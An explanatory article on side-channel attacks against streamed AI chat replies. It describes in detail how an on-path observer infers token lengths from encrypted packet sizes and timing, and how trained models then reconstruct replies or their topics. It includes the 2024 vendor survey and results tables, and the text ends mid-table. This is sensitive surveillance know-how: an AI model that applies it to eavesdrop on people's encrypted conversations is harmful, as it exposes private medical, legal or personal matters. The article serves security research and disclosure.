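# What the timing and length of streamed AI replies reveal about prompts and sessions

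## How a streamed reply travels, and what an observer can see

AI chat services such as ChatGPT usually stream a reply, sending it in small pieces while the model is still writing, so the user does not wait long for the first word. Encryption hides the text from anyone watching the network, but not the size of each piece or when it arrives. Both depend on what the model is writing, what the user asked and how the service runs its servers. Security researchers call this kind of unintended leak a side channel. Since 2024 they have used this one to recover parts of encrypted replies and, more reliably, to tell what a conversation is about.

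### From the question to the reply

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and a tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits text into them. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I have an itchy rash", which splits into five tokens, one per word. Some words split further, so "tokenize" may become "token" and "ize". A space usually belongs to the word that follows it, which makes the token for "rash" five characters long, and punctuation marks tend to be tokens of their own. Tokenizers differ between model families in details like the handling of apostrophes, but the major vendors make theirs public because developers who build on the models need them. An eavesdropper can therefore find out how a given model would split any sentence.

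The prompt goes to the service as a single message. The server adds it to the other text the model has to take into account, such as the operator's standing instructions, documents the user has attached and earlier exchanges in the conversation. All of this text together is the context window. A turn is one prompt and its reply, and a session is a series of turns between one user (or program) and a service. Because earlier turns stay in the context, a four-word question near the end of a session can be preceded by thousands of tokens.

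The model then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole context once and can handle many tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Weiss and colleagues write this dependence as p(rᵢ | P, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), the probability of the i-th reply token given the prompt P and the earlier reply tokens. Prefill accounts for much of the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the reply. Decode determines the timing of the rest. Operators speed up prefill with a prefix cache, which stores results for the start of a context so they can be reused if a later request begins with the same text. They speed up decode with speculative decoding, in which the main model checks guesses for several tokens in one step, and the guesses take little compute to produce.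 Both methods save more time on some requests than on others, so the timing of a reply depends on the text.

The server sends tokens as the model generates them. Weiss and colleagues inspected the traffic of popular assistants in early 2024 and found services that sent a new message for every token. Other deployments put several tokens into one packet, the unit in which networks carry data. An observer can then work out only the tokens' combined length, according to *NetEcho* (2025).

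### Why encryption leaves the size visible

The server encrypts each piece with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put its effect on size in one line:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The plaintext is the readable data, and the ciphertext that travels over the network is longer by a small constant, C. The usual ciphers, AES-GCM and ChaCha20, generate random-looking bytes from a secret key and combine them with the text byte by byte, so a hundred bytes of text give a hundred bytes of ciphertext, plus C. Some older ciphers work on fixed blocks of, say, 16 bytes and round every message up to a whole number of blocks, which blurs differences of a few characters.

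The exact value of C follows from the TLS standard. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the length of an encrypted record (the unit in which TLS sends data) as the length of the content, plus any padding, plus one byte for the content type, plus whatever the cipher adds. The two ciphers above add 16 bytes, so C is 17 when there is no padding. An observer can read each record's length from its header, which is unencrypted because the receiver needs the length to find the end of the record. A piece containing " sorry" (six characters with its space) is four bytes longer than an otherwise identical piece containing " I", both before and after encryption.

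McDonald and Bar Or stress that this is not a flaw in the cipher. Recording more replies does not bring an observer any closer to finding the key or decrypting the text. The IETF (2024), the body that publishes internet standards, wrote in a draft of the TLS standard that "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits". In an appendix to the final version, Rescorla warns that TLS is open to traffic analysis, meaning inference from the length and timing of messages, and that the protocol includes no specific defence.

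TLS includes optional padding, meaningless bytes that the sender can add before encryption. Rescorla leaves others to decide when and how much to pad, and adds that robust defences will probably slow traffic down and increase its volume. Many applications never use padding. *TLS1.3 record padding*, a 2022 message on a Java developers' mailing list, mentions that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, does not pad records by default. Most of the AI vendors that Weiss and colleagues examined in early 2024 did not pad either, though some have since introduced countermeasures.

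### The trace

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, define what an observer ends up with as a list of triples:

F = {(t₁, s₁, d₁), …, (tₙ, sₙ, dₙ)}

The trace lists each packet's time since the start of the recording (t), its size (s) and its direction, to or from the user (d). The table below shows an invented trace for the opening of a reply to the question about the rash. In this example, each piece carries one token, 100 bytes of fixed formatting and the 17 bytes that encryption adds. The sizes leave out the small network overhead.

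| Time (seconds) | Size (bytes) | Direction | Hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 900 | from user | the prompt |
| 0.62 | 119 | to user | "Oh" |
| 0.65 | 120 | to user | " no" |
| 0.67 | 118 | to user | "!" |
| 0.70 | 119 | to user | " I" |
| 0.73 | 119 | to user | "'m" |
| 0.75 | 123 | to user | " sorry" |

The observer has the first three columns and wants to learn the fourth, or at least something about it. In this short extract, the sizes rise and fall with the lengths of the tokens, the wait of 0.62 seconds reflects prefill, and the gaps of two or three hundredths of a second reflect decode. When the reply ends, the observer can also see its total length. Pouryousef and colleagues call an unbroken run of data-carrying packets in one direction a burst. A simple turn is then a short burst from the user followed by a long one back, and a session is a series of such pairs.

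Pouryousef and colleagues found that the choice of model affects how a reply streams, while the type of prompt affects how much the model generates and for how long, but a single recording mixes the two effects. A long gap between packets may mean that the model took longer to generate a token or that the server held tokens back to send them together, and the observer cannot tell which from the gap alone.

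### Two positions for an observer

Most of the research assumes an on-path observer, someone who can record encrypted traffic between the user and the service but not decrypt it. McDonald and Bar Or have in mind an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi. This observer doesn't alter the traffic and has no access to the user's device or the server, so neither side sees any sign of the recording. The observer can also analyse the recording months later with better methods.

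A real on-path observer normally sees network addresses too, and can often tell from them which AI service somebody is using. Pouryousef and colleagues withheld addresses from their observer to test how much size and timing reveal on their own. The size and timing of traffic are among the things that stay visible even when website names and lookups are encrypted, according to a draft on website fingerprinting from the IRTF, the research counterpart of the IETF.

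*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, describes the drawbacks of observing from this position for an organisation that might want to monitor its own network. The organisation needs a capture point on the path and has to train a separate model for each agent and provider. The result is a probability, which doesn't identify the program or person that produced the traffic.

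AI services run many customers' requests on the same servers, and a co-tenant is another customer sharing the victim's server. Unlike an on-path observer, a co-tenant sees none of the victim's packets and can be anywhere in the world, but can send requests to the shared server and time the answers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes an attacker who has valid access to a shared service but cannot read another customer's prompt or the server's memory. The attacker guesses how somebody's prompt begins, sends that text, and uses the time to first token as a clue to whether the server has processed it before. An on-path observer starts from a trace and looks for the text behind it, whereas a co-tenant must already have a guess and gets only a yes or no. The co-tenant's attack is therefore effective against prompts with predictable wording and nearly useless against a prompt nobody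 would think to guess.

Some attackers get even closer and run code on the victim's own machine. For example, *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) is about reconstructing a local model's output from cache traces, which reflect how a program uses the processor's fast memory.

### Many conversations, one trace

The token lengths in the invented trace are 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 and 6. Both "Oh no!" and "No go." fit the first three. Weiss and colleagues illustrate how fast the alternatives multiply with the sentence "She has a ____ and a ____". If the observer knows every word except a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, about 800,000 grammatical sentences fit, because English has at least 880 of the former and 905 of the latter. In a real reply of several paragraphs, the observer would have to infer every word.

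The trace cannot choose among these candidates. If the lengths come through exactly, a text R either matches the observed token-length sequence T or it does not. For the texts that match, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | T) = P(R) / Σ P(R′),

where the sum runs over every text R′ with the token lengths T. Observing T removes all the texts that do not fit and leaves the relative odds of the rest exactly as they were. Everything else has to come from P(R), the probability that the model would have written R in the first place. Luckily for the observer, these probabilities are very uneven. "She has a boat and a house" and "She has a rind and a quark" have the same lengths, and nobody would hesitate between them.

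An observer therefore needs outside knowledge of likely text. Weiss and colleagues identify two sources. The first is that text tends to stay coherent over long stretches, so after a sentence on how to apply itch cream, the next may well be about how often to use it. The second is the assistant's style. Chat models repeat characteristic phrasings, and an observer can collect examples from public datasets or by opening an account.

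Many observers would also be satisfied with less than the exact text. Somebody who wants to know only whether a conversation is about money laundering, the subject that McDonald and Bar Or used in their tests, can in principle add up the probabilities of all the texts on that subject that fit the trace, without working out which is right. In practice, a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, identifies the subject directly from recorded traces. It also has to cope with the same prompt producing different traces, because services usually pick tokens partly at random, which changes the reply, and because the load on the server and network alters the timing even when the reply is identical.

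### Earlier attacks on encrypted traffic

Researchers had studied the same problem for more than twenty years before anyone examined it in chatbots. SSH, a protocol for working on a remote computer over an encrypted connection, sends each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user presses the key. Song, Wagner and Tian (2001), in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, showed that the gaps between packets reveal information about the keys, because people type two letters faster with alternating hands than with the same finger. Each pair of keystrokes leaked about one bit of information, which was enough to speed up an exhaustive search for random passwords of seven or eight characters by a factor of 50.

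Encrypted internet calls leaked information through packet size. To save bandwidth, some calls used variable-bit-rate coding, which takes more data for a vowel than for an "f" or an "s", and the encryption preserved these differences in length. *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic* showed how to identify the callers' language from packet sizes. In *Spot me if you can*, Wright, Ballard and colleagues later found particular phrases in encrypted calls, with an average accuracy of 50% and over 90% for some phrases. They needed no recording of the speaker's voice and could build a phrase's expected pattern from its individual sounds.

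*Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) found that encrypted health, tax, investment and search sites leaked surprisingly detailed information. Search suggestions are especially similar to streaming. While a user types, the browser sends the unfinished query to the search engine after every key, and each request is about one byte longer than the last. *What Are You Searching For?* (Monaco, 2019) combined the timing of the keys with two weak clues from the request sizes, and used a language model to rank the possible queries. The right query was among 50 guesses 15% of the time, which is modest but far better than any single clue would have achieved.

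The largest body of earlier work is on website fingerprinting, in which an observer tries to identify a page by comparing the trace of a visit with traces of known pages. This can work even when the visitor uses Tor, a network designed for anonymity. Pouryousef and colleagues repeat a warning from this work that laboratory results may not carry over to real traffic, where conditions change and defenders adapt. The same doubt applies to many of the success rates for AI services, since researchers mostly obtained them from traffic they had generated themselves.

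Language models make parts of the observer's task harder. A website fingerprinter can choose from a list of existing pages, but a model writes a new reply each time. Each token also arrives whole, so the observer doesn't get the clues to individual letters that an SSH session gives. But a long streamed reply supplies hundreds of measurements in order, and the time the model takes to compute it varies with the text. Training data is also easier to get than samples of a stranger's typing, because anyone with an account can collect thousands of replies from the model that wrote the intercepted one. Weiss and colleagues instead used a public dataset of AI chats to train language models that translate sequences of token lengths into sentences. To their knowledge, this was the first use of generative AI to carry out a side-channel attack.

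## From packet sizes to token lengths

An observer who wants to reconstruct a reply needs the lengths of its tokens, but a trace contains only the sizes of packets. Weiss and colleagues write the sequence of token lengths as T = [t₁, …, tₙ], where tᵢ = |rᵢ| is the number of characters in the i-th token of the reply. To get T from the trace, the observer has to find the reply, reassemble split messages, and subtract the size of everything that isn't new text.

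Token lengths are easy to infer from packet sizes only when each token is sent in its own message. In *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, a set of measurements for a mobile-network standards body, Bouazizi (2026) distinguishes tokens from the messages a service delivers and from packets. A message may contain several tokens, and a packet may hold all or part of a message.

### Finding the reply

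The observer first keeps only traffic that comes from the server's known addresses and uses the expected protocol. In early 2024, ChatGPT used QUIC, a transport protocol with built-in encryption, and Microsoft's Copilot used TLS over the older TCP.

The observer next has to find where the reply begins and ends. Weiss and colleagues learned how to do this by using each service themselves. They had the keys to their own connections, so they could compare the decrypted messages with the encrypted packets. ChatGPT sent a fixed preamble of 4,200 bytes before each reply, and at the end the message size jumped by 71 bytes. In between, the messages grew steadily, because each one repeated the whole reply so far and added the latest token. An observer can look for this steady growth, follow it back to its first packet, and discard any control packets that interrupt it.

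Messages that carry only the new token don't grow in this way, so a control packet is easier to mistake for part of the reply. In *MINT* (2026), Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI services. They found that many replies began with a 24-byte control packet, and they ignored everything under 50 bytes. They also found that programs calling a service through its API used a single connection with clearly separate stages, while a browser spread the same prompt over several simultaneous connections. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can already separate one exchange from the next, so their accuracy figures leave out any errors in doing so.

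### Rejoining split messages

ChatGPT's QUIC packets held at most 1,200 bytes, including a 28-byte header, so a message longer than 1,172 bytes had to be split across packets. According to Weiss and colleagues, such a message of m bytes fills ⌊m / 1172⌋ packets completely and leaves one more packet of (m mod 1172) + 28 bytes.

For example, a message of 2,500 bytes becomes packets of 1,200, 1,200 and 184 bytes. Because the split follows a fixed rule, the observer can recover the original size with simple arithmetic: 2 × 1,172 + (184 − 28) = 2,500. On a graph, the packet sizes of a long reply form a sawtooth pattern, and the corrected sizes rise steadily.

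With TLS over TCP, an observer can read sizes directly from the TLS record headers, as McDonald and Bar Or did. The length given there stays the same however the network splits the record into packets. QUIC has no such headers, so an observer has to work from the packets.

### Subtracting the rest

If each message repeats the text so far, the length of a token is the difference between two successive messages:

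tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

If each message carries only the new token, the observer subtracts a fixed overhead h, the formatting that surrounds every token:

tᵢ = |packetᵢ| − h

The table shows both methods applied to a sentence from Weiss and colleagues, "I need more details about your rash." The overhead of 100 bytes is invented.

| Token | Length | Message size if it repeats the text so far | Message size if it carries only the new token |
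|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| " need" | 5 | 106 | 105 |
| " more" | 5 | 111 | 105 |
| " details" | 8 | 119 | 108 |
| " about" | 6 | 125 | 106 |
| " your" | 5 | 130 | 105 |
| " rash" | 5 | 135 | 105 |
| "." | 1 | 136 | 101 |

In the cumulative case, the overhead cancels out. Messages of 101 and 106 bytes differ by 5, and they would still differ by 5 if the formatting took up 1,000 bytes instead of 100. The observer needs to know h only for the first token. In the other case, every length depends on h. An observer can find h by opening an account and inspecting a few messages. Weiss and colleagues also suggest taking the smallest packet in the reply and assuming that it holds a single character. This works in the example, where the smallest message is 101 bytes. But if the shortest token in a reply had two characters, every length would come out one character too short.

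Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows the fixed-overhead case in real traffic. The company, which runs internet infrastructure and hosts AI models, asked one of its models about Portugal and recorded the reply. A 95-byte packet held "Port" and the next, of 93 bytes, held "ug". Subtracting the length of the text from the size of each packet leaves an overhead of 91 bytes both times.

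The formatting can be far larger than the text. In Bouazizi's measurements, streamed replies took up about 398 to 440 bytes per token, so a five-character token made up little more than 1% of the traffic used to send it. An observer can still work out the token's length by subtracting the formatting, however large, as long as its size stays constant.

Some formatting varies in length. *NetEcho* gives the example of Silicon Flow, a Chinese platform that adds running token counts to every message. The message grows by a byte whenever a count gains a digit, such as from 999 to 1,000. The observer can count the reply's tokens and estimate the prompt's length, which limits the error to a few tokens around the change.

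Other extra fields leak more than the token's length. Developers can ask some services to return the probability of each token, and the message then also lists the token's bytes as decimal numbers. The letters a, b and c take two digits (97 to 99) and the other lower-case letters take three, so the message's size depends partly on which letters the token contains. *NetEcho* describes this as finer information than the token's length. It is also noisier, because the printed probability varies in length from "0.0" to a number with 18 decimal places.

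All these calculations give lengths in bytes. In plain English text a character is one byte, and Weiss and colleagues assume English throughout. An accented letter usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character three, so the same number of bytes can represent fewer characters in other languages.

### Punctuation, lists and tokenizers

Token lengths alone reveal some of the reply's structure. A word's token includes the space before it, so even "a" has a length of two in the middle of a sentence, while a full stop or comma has a length of one. Weiss and colleagues conclude that tokens of length one are "almost certainly punctuation marks".

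The rule fails on the first token of the example, "I", which has no space before it and is therefore the same length as the full stop at the end. Numerals are another exception. A numbered list typically begins with a colon and two line breaks, which form one token of length three, followed by "1" and a full stop. The pattern 3, 1, 1 is a useful sign of a list, but the first 1 is the length of a digit. A tokenizer that splits "I'm" into "I", an apostrophe and "m" would add another exception.

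Weiss and colleagues split a reply into rough sentences after every token of length 1, then try to turn each sentence back into text. Because a comma and a full stop both have length 1, they merge any segment of fewer than ten tokens with the next. In their example, the reply continues with "Where is it, and what does it look like?", which adds the lengths 6, 3, 3, 1, 4, 5, 5, 3, 5, 5 and 1 to the eight in the table.

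Splitting after each one puts "I" into a segment by itself. The merging rule fixes this by joining "I" to the words after it. But the first sentence has only eight tokens, so the rule also joins it to "Where is it," and leaves "and what does it look like?" as a separate segment, splitting the question at its comma. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes errors and rely on training to adapt their language model to them. They treat lists separately, moving the 3, 1, 1 to the start of the next segment so that each item begins with its number.

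The interpretation of the lengths also depends on the tokenizer. *NetEcho* compares how two tokenizers split "severability", a common heading in contracts. DeepSeek's produces "sever" and "ability" (lengths 5 and 7), while GPT's produces "se", "ver" and "ability" (lengths 2, 3 and 7). Both add up to 12, but an observer who expected the wrong tokenizer would look for a word of two or three letters that isn't there. The observer must therefore know or work out which model wrote the reply.

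### What blurs the lengths

Weiss and colleagues found that real services disrupted the clean sequence of token lengths in three ways, and they had to train separate versions of their language model to handle these cases.

Microsoft's Copilot sent the first token with a preamble of varying length, which contained details such as relevant web addresses. This hid the lengths of the first two tokens. If only the first message contained the preamble, that would explain why two lengths were hidden, because the first message's size and the difference between the first and second messages' sizes would both depend on the preamble's unknown length.

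OpenAI's services often held tokens briefly and sent them together, depending on the time of day. Over a 24-hour period, the first two tokens of a reply arrived together 80% of the time, while later tokens were rarely grouped. In the example, "I" and " need" would appear as a single token of length six, the same length as " about", so an observer couldn't tell from the length that a token was missing.

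OpenAI's API for GPT-4 grouped every two tokens, which hides more of the information about token lengths. The eight lengths in the example become four: 6, 13, 11 and 6. Grouping combines the full stop with " rash", which removes the easiest clue to where the sentence ends.

Later services grouped tokens less predictably. In the API traffic that *NetEcho* examined in 2025, 98% of GPT's packets held two tokens, and the exceptions break a method that relies on strict pairs. DeepSeek's API mostly put one to three tokens in a packet. Bouazizi reports an average of about 3.27 tokens per message in measurements from 2026. Nguyen and colleagues note that providers don't disclose how they divide tokens among packets.

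An observer can sometimes work out how many tokens a packet contains. Packets from DeepSeek's API arrived at steady intervals, and their sizes were close to whole multiples of one another because each token came with about 264 bytes of formatting. *NetEcho* gives the example of an 804-byte packet. A packet with one short token measures about 266 bytes, and 804 is roughly three times that, so the packet contains three tokens. Their formatting takes up 3 × 264 = 792 bytes, leaving 12 characters for the tokens themselves. The observer can't tell whether the token lengths are 4, 4 and 4, or 1, 5 and 6, or any of 53 other ordered combinations.

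DeepSeek's own chatbot sent the same kind of reply one token per packet, with 102 bytes of overhead, which revealed the length of each token. So the same model can be more or less exposed depending on whether someone uses it through a website or a program.

The number of tokens in a group is also informative. In DeepSeek's traffic, packets of three tokens tended to mark a new line or list item, but *NetEcho* found no such pattern for GPT. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) tested a defence that hides token lengths by padding every token to the same size, but the packet sizes still revealed how many tokens the server had sent together.

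Other distortions come from the network and from the recording equipment. Nguyen and colleagues found that 11.5% of the packets they recorded on the user's side were distorted. Some were "superpackets", larger than any packet the network had carried, because the network card had merged several packets before passing them to the recording software. Turning off this merging eliminated the superpackets, but some implausibly long gaps between packets remained.

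Poor connections mainly disrupt the order and timing of packets. *Eloquent* (2024) describes replies from the ChatGPT API over an unstable phone connection. Some packets were lost, and the retransmitted copies arrived around the ninth second, after many packets with later tokens. TCP numbers its data in an unencrypted header, so an observer can restore the order and recover the lengths, but not the original timing.

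If the observer fails to record one of a series of cumulative messages, the next difference in size covers two tokens, and every later difference is correct. But if the service sends separate messages, the observer can't tell from the remaining sizes that a token is missing.

*NetEcho* tested how much such faults matter by randomly deleting some packets, swapping others, and checking whether a classifier could still recognise the subject of medical conversations. With DeepSeek's chatbot, accuracy stayed at about 98% even when the deletion and swap rates both reached 10%. With a chatbot built on GPT, accuracy fell from 94% when both rates were 1% to 16% when both were 10%. But the GPT results are erratic. With deletions alone, accuracy was 44% at a rate of 7% and 70% at 10%, so unstable training of the classifier, rather than the missing packets, probably explains part of the drop.

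### What a sequence of lengths can narrow down

A single length reveals very little. Weiss and colleagues showed this with a sentence containing two blanks, for which there were 880 × 905 possible pairs of nouns. Longer sequences are more useful because a guess has to fit every length at once. Suppose that two unrelated tokens have the same length one time in five. A particular wrong phrase of ten tokens would then fit by accident about once in ten million attempts (5¹⁰ is roughly 9.8 million). Stock phrases that a chatbot uses often are therefore easy to recognise, and so are some names. Weiss and colleagues often recovered "Yellowstone National Park" perfectly, whatever the surrounding text. The replies they used averaged about 12.6 segments of 17.5 tokens each, which gives some 220 lengths to test a guess against.

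Even so, some sensible texts have the same token lengths and cannot be told apart. In one of Weiss and colleagues' examples, a sentence about the harmful effect of alcohol on "liver function" was reconstructed as one about "sleep patterns". If each of these words is one token, both phrases have the lengths 6 and 9. The other lengths in the sentence were enough to identify alcohol as the subject, but measuring sizes could not have corrected the last two words.

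### The services exposed in early 2024

Before publishing the attack, Weiss and colleagues checked which services leaked token lengths. The table lists their results and the method that worked on each service. Cloudflare's Workers AI appears in their March 2024 preprint but not in the version published that August.

| Result in early 2024 | Method | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Differences between messages | ChatGPT, OpenAI's GPT marketplace, Microsoft Copilot |
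| Exposed | Subtracting a fixed overhead | OpenAI API, Anthropic's Claude, Writesonic, Notion, ClickUp, TextCortex, CKEditor, Cloudflare Workers AI |
| Possibly exposed | Differences between messages | Poe, Perplexity, CopyAI |
| Not listed as exposed | None given | Google Bard, GitHub Copilot |

The survey's entry for the OpenAI API is uncertain. It lists the API under the fixed-overhead method, but Weiss and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the API's messages repeated all the earlier tokens.

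The survey is now out of date. Weiss and colleagues began contacting the vendors on 1 February 2024, and most acknowledged the problem and changed their systems within a month. Cloudflare added random padding to its messages. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKEditor's maker CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks, though they may still have fixed the leak. By 2025, *NetEcho* listed Anthropic's Claude chatbot and those of OpenAI and Google among the services that grouped and padded their tokens, so that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes.

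## Reconstructing the reply from token lengths

Weiss and colleagues treated recovering a reply as translating token lengths into English. In principle, the model that generated the reply would be the best translator, but the chat services didn't reveal its probabilities for each token, and the observer doesn't know the prompt those probabilities depend on. The team therefore trained substitutes, starting from T5, a family of Google language models built to turn one text into another.

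### Two models and a chain of guesses

T5 could already read numbers, but it knew nothing about the lengths of tokens. Weiss and colleagues gave it a new symbol for each length. The symbol _5 stands for any token of five characters, so "I need more details about your rash." becomes:

_1 _5 _5 _8 _6 _5 _5 _1

The model receives these symbols with an instruction to translate them into English. Training then adjusts the model to give the correct sentence a higher probability.

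One model, T5-large, reconstructs only the first segment of a reply. A smaller model, T5-base, reconstructs every later segment and also receives the text of the previous segment, which helps it stay on the subject. Using separate models is useful because assistants tend to open with phrases like "Sure, I can provide information on", which are rare later in the reply.

If T₀, T₁ and so on are the lengths in successive segments, the guesses are:

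R̂₀ = argmax p_A(R | T₀)

R̂ᵢ = argmax p_B(R | Tᵢ, R̂ᵢ₋₁) for every later segment

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities the two models assign to a candidate text R, and argmax means the candidate with the highest probability. The models pick words partly at random, so the observer runs them several times on each segment, keeps the most probable result and uses it as context for the next segment. Weiss and colleagues judged this ranking to be fairly close to an ideal one that always kept the candidate closest to the true text.

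Errors can spread from one segment to the next because the second model was trained with the true previous segment but uses only a guess at it during an attack. A good guess for the opening usually led to a successful guess for the whole reply. After a very poor guess for the opening, accuracy tended to improve over the next few sentences, so the token lengths could sometimes steer later guesses back towards the right subject.

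### Learning the assistant's style

Training requires many examples of text paired with its token lengths, which a program can compute from any text. Weiss and colleagues used UltraChat, a public dataset of 1.5 million conversations with an OpenAI model. They took the first reply from each of about 570,000 conversations that began with a general question, and set aside 10,000 replies to check progress during training and another 10,000 for the final test. Training took about two days for the first model and ten for the second.

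They compare this to a known-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker already has some of the original text. Here the observer has thousands of other texts by the same AI assistant, but none of the victim's conversation.

The paper attributes the replies to GPT-4 Turbo. UltraChat came out in May 2023, months before OpenAI released that model, so an earlier model probably generated them.

To keep the test fair, the team removed any test prompt that contained all the same words as a training prompt or began with the same eight words. Rephrased versions of a question could still appear in both sets, so the main results describe an observer who has trained on the subjects people are asking about.

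### When a guess counts as a success

An observer who learns that somebody asked about divorce has learned something private, even if many of the recovered words are wrong. For this reason, Weiss and colleagues mainly measured similarity of meaning. They used a small language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If u is the embedding of the original and v is the embedding of the guess, their cosine similarity is:

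φ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and identical texts score 1. When the model reconstructed a sentence about cider in Normandy as one about coral bleaching, the score was 0.12.

To decide what score should count as a success, the team surveyed 100 people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The survey used 50 pairs of originals and guesses, with scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 1. Participants said whether each guess revealed the content or topic of the original "in any way". Most said yes when the score was above about 0.5, so the team made that the threshold.

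This is a lenient standard. One guess passed with a score of 0.53 even though it changed foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" to foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation". An observer would correctly conclude that the reply was about food and health, but would be wrong about what the user wanted.

The threshold is even less informative when all the conversations are on similar topics. *NetEcho* applied it to medical and legal conversations, where the example replies retrieved at the start of the attack already had average similarities of 0.86 and 0.84 to the real replies. UltraChat's questions are much more varied, so an unrelated guess is less likely to pass by chance.

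An AI judge is an alternative, but it makes mistakes too. *Detokenization Leaks*, which has the same lead author as the 2024 paper, used GPT-4.1-mini to decide whether a guess had the same meaning as the original. The judge accepted a guess about cyanobacteria and fungi in place of a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. The cosine similarity was only 0.45, so the threshold would have correctly rejected that guess. The judge was right to reject another guess, which turned a statement about moderate beer drinking into one about athletes and eating disorders, but the threshold would have accepted it because it scored 0.53.

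### The published results

The table shows how Weiss and colleagues' method performed on the 10,000 test replies when it had the exact length of every token. The rows cover increasingly long parts of each reply, from the first segment alone to the full text.

| Segments included | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
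| First 2 | 44.8% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| First 5 | 38.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| First 10 | 37.5% | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

The success rate stops falling after about five segments, while the share of close matches keeps shrinking. This suggests that the guesses often stay on the right subject even as their wording becomes less like the original.

The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of the first segments of an assistant's responses and revealed the topic of 53%. The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of responses, which makes them easy to misread. For whole responses, they are about 9% and 38%.

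The preprint by Weiss and colleagues reported slightly higher figures, 29% and 55%, which appeared in early press coverage. *Hackers can read private AI-assistant chats even though they're encrypted*, an Ars Technica report reposted by Ben-Gurion University, states that the attack achieved "perfect word accuracy" 29% of the time. In the published results, the comparable 27% is the share of first segments with a similarity above 0.9, and fewer than half of those were identical to the original.

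A long reconstructed reply can score very high and still contain substantial errors. One list of advice on self-compassion scored 0.93. The model recovered most of the headings, including "Practice mindfulness" and "Accept your imperfections", but invented parts of the explanations underneath. It changed advice to avoid being "self-critical or negative" into advice to avoid "going into a battle or argument". It also numbered the six items 1, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 6. One-digit numbers all have the same length, so the observer has to infer them from the order of the items.

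### A success and a failure

In one successful example, the assistant wrote about "several important legal considerations that couples should be aware of when considering a divorce". The model recovered the whole passage except for two words, replacing "important" with "potential" and "couples" with "someone". The similarity was 0.92. Each wrong word has as many letters as the right one, and neither mistake matters much to an observer who wants to know what the user asked about.

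The failure also starts well. The original and the guess include these passages:

- Original: "strategies for team leaders to balance the needs of individual team members with"
- Guess: "strategies for film studios to balance the needs of production with staying true"

If each word is one token, all 13 lengths match. The model guessed "film studios", which was plausible but wrong, and the next words had to fit both the lengths and the new subject. After this point, the guess no longer fits. The original ends with "the needs of the team as a whole", while the guess ends with "to the story of a movie", which is two words shorter. About two-thirds of the words in the complete guess also occur in the original, but the similarity is only 0.44 because the subject is wrong.

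The model learns to match the observed token lengths, but it isn't forced to and can depart from them to produce a more natural sentence. The method ranks guesses by the model's confidence and doesn't separately check their lengths. Such a check would have rejected the guess about film studios.

Weiss and colleagues give another example of a guess that departs from the token lengths, in which "transferable skills" became "language and skills". But the guess fits the lengths exactly if the tokenizer splits "transferable" into "transfer" and "able". Counting the space before each word, "transfer" and "language" both have a length of 9, and "able" and "and" both have a length of 4. The mistake would then come from different words having the same token lengths.

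### Where the accuracy comes from

To test whether the special training was necessary, Weiss and colleagues tried two simpler methods. In one, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a list of token lengths with a worked example and asked for a matching sentence. In the other, Flan-T5-XL, a larger relative of their models that they had not trained for the task, built a sentence by choosing the most probable token of the correct length at each step. Their trained models did far better than either, and the paper reports a baseline success rate of 0.07%.

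The comparison with GPT-4 was not entirely fair. The instructions described the numbers as word lengths, but the example also counted spaces, so "allergies" had a length of 10 instead of 9. Clearer instructions might have helped GPT-4. The step-by-step method has a different weakness, which is that it chooses each token before checking whether the remaining lengths allow a sensible ending.

Another test replaced the assistant's replies in the training data with C4, a large collection of ordinary web text. The success rate on first segments fell from 53% to 5%, so most of the attack's accuracy depends on knowing how the assistant writes rather than on general knowledge of English. Weiss and colleagues point out that keeping old chats private would not stop the attack completely. In practice it would hardly slow an observer, since new examples are easy to collect.

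The success rate also depends on whether the training data covers the subject of the reply. The team showed GPT-4 Turbo a large sample of UltraChat, asked it to write prompts about other topics, and collected the replies. The success rate on these replies was 28%. An observer interested in a particular subject would therefore do better to include it in the training data.

Yisroel Mirsky, who co-wrote the paper, described a similar limit in the report reposted by Ben-Gurion University. He said the attack was very good at common questions, such as those about history or requests for advice, but struggled with "arbitrary content" like the solution to a puzzle.

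### Results on real services

The tests above used perfect sequences of lengths. Weiss and colleagues also attacked traffic from four services, using versions of their models trained to handle missing or grouped tokens. The next table gives the results for first segments. OpenAI's marketplace offered customised versions of ChatGPT, and the company's API always sent tokens in pairs.

| Service | Success without buffering | Success with buffering | Similarity above 0.9, with buffering |
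|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser | 38.2% | 35.6% | 13.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT marketplace | 53.0% | 50.3% | 22.9% |
| OpenAI API | 17.7% | 17.7% | 5.1% |
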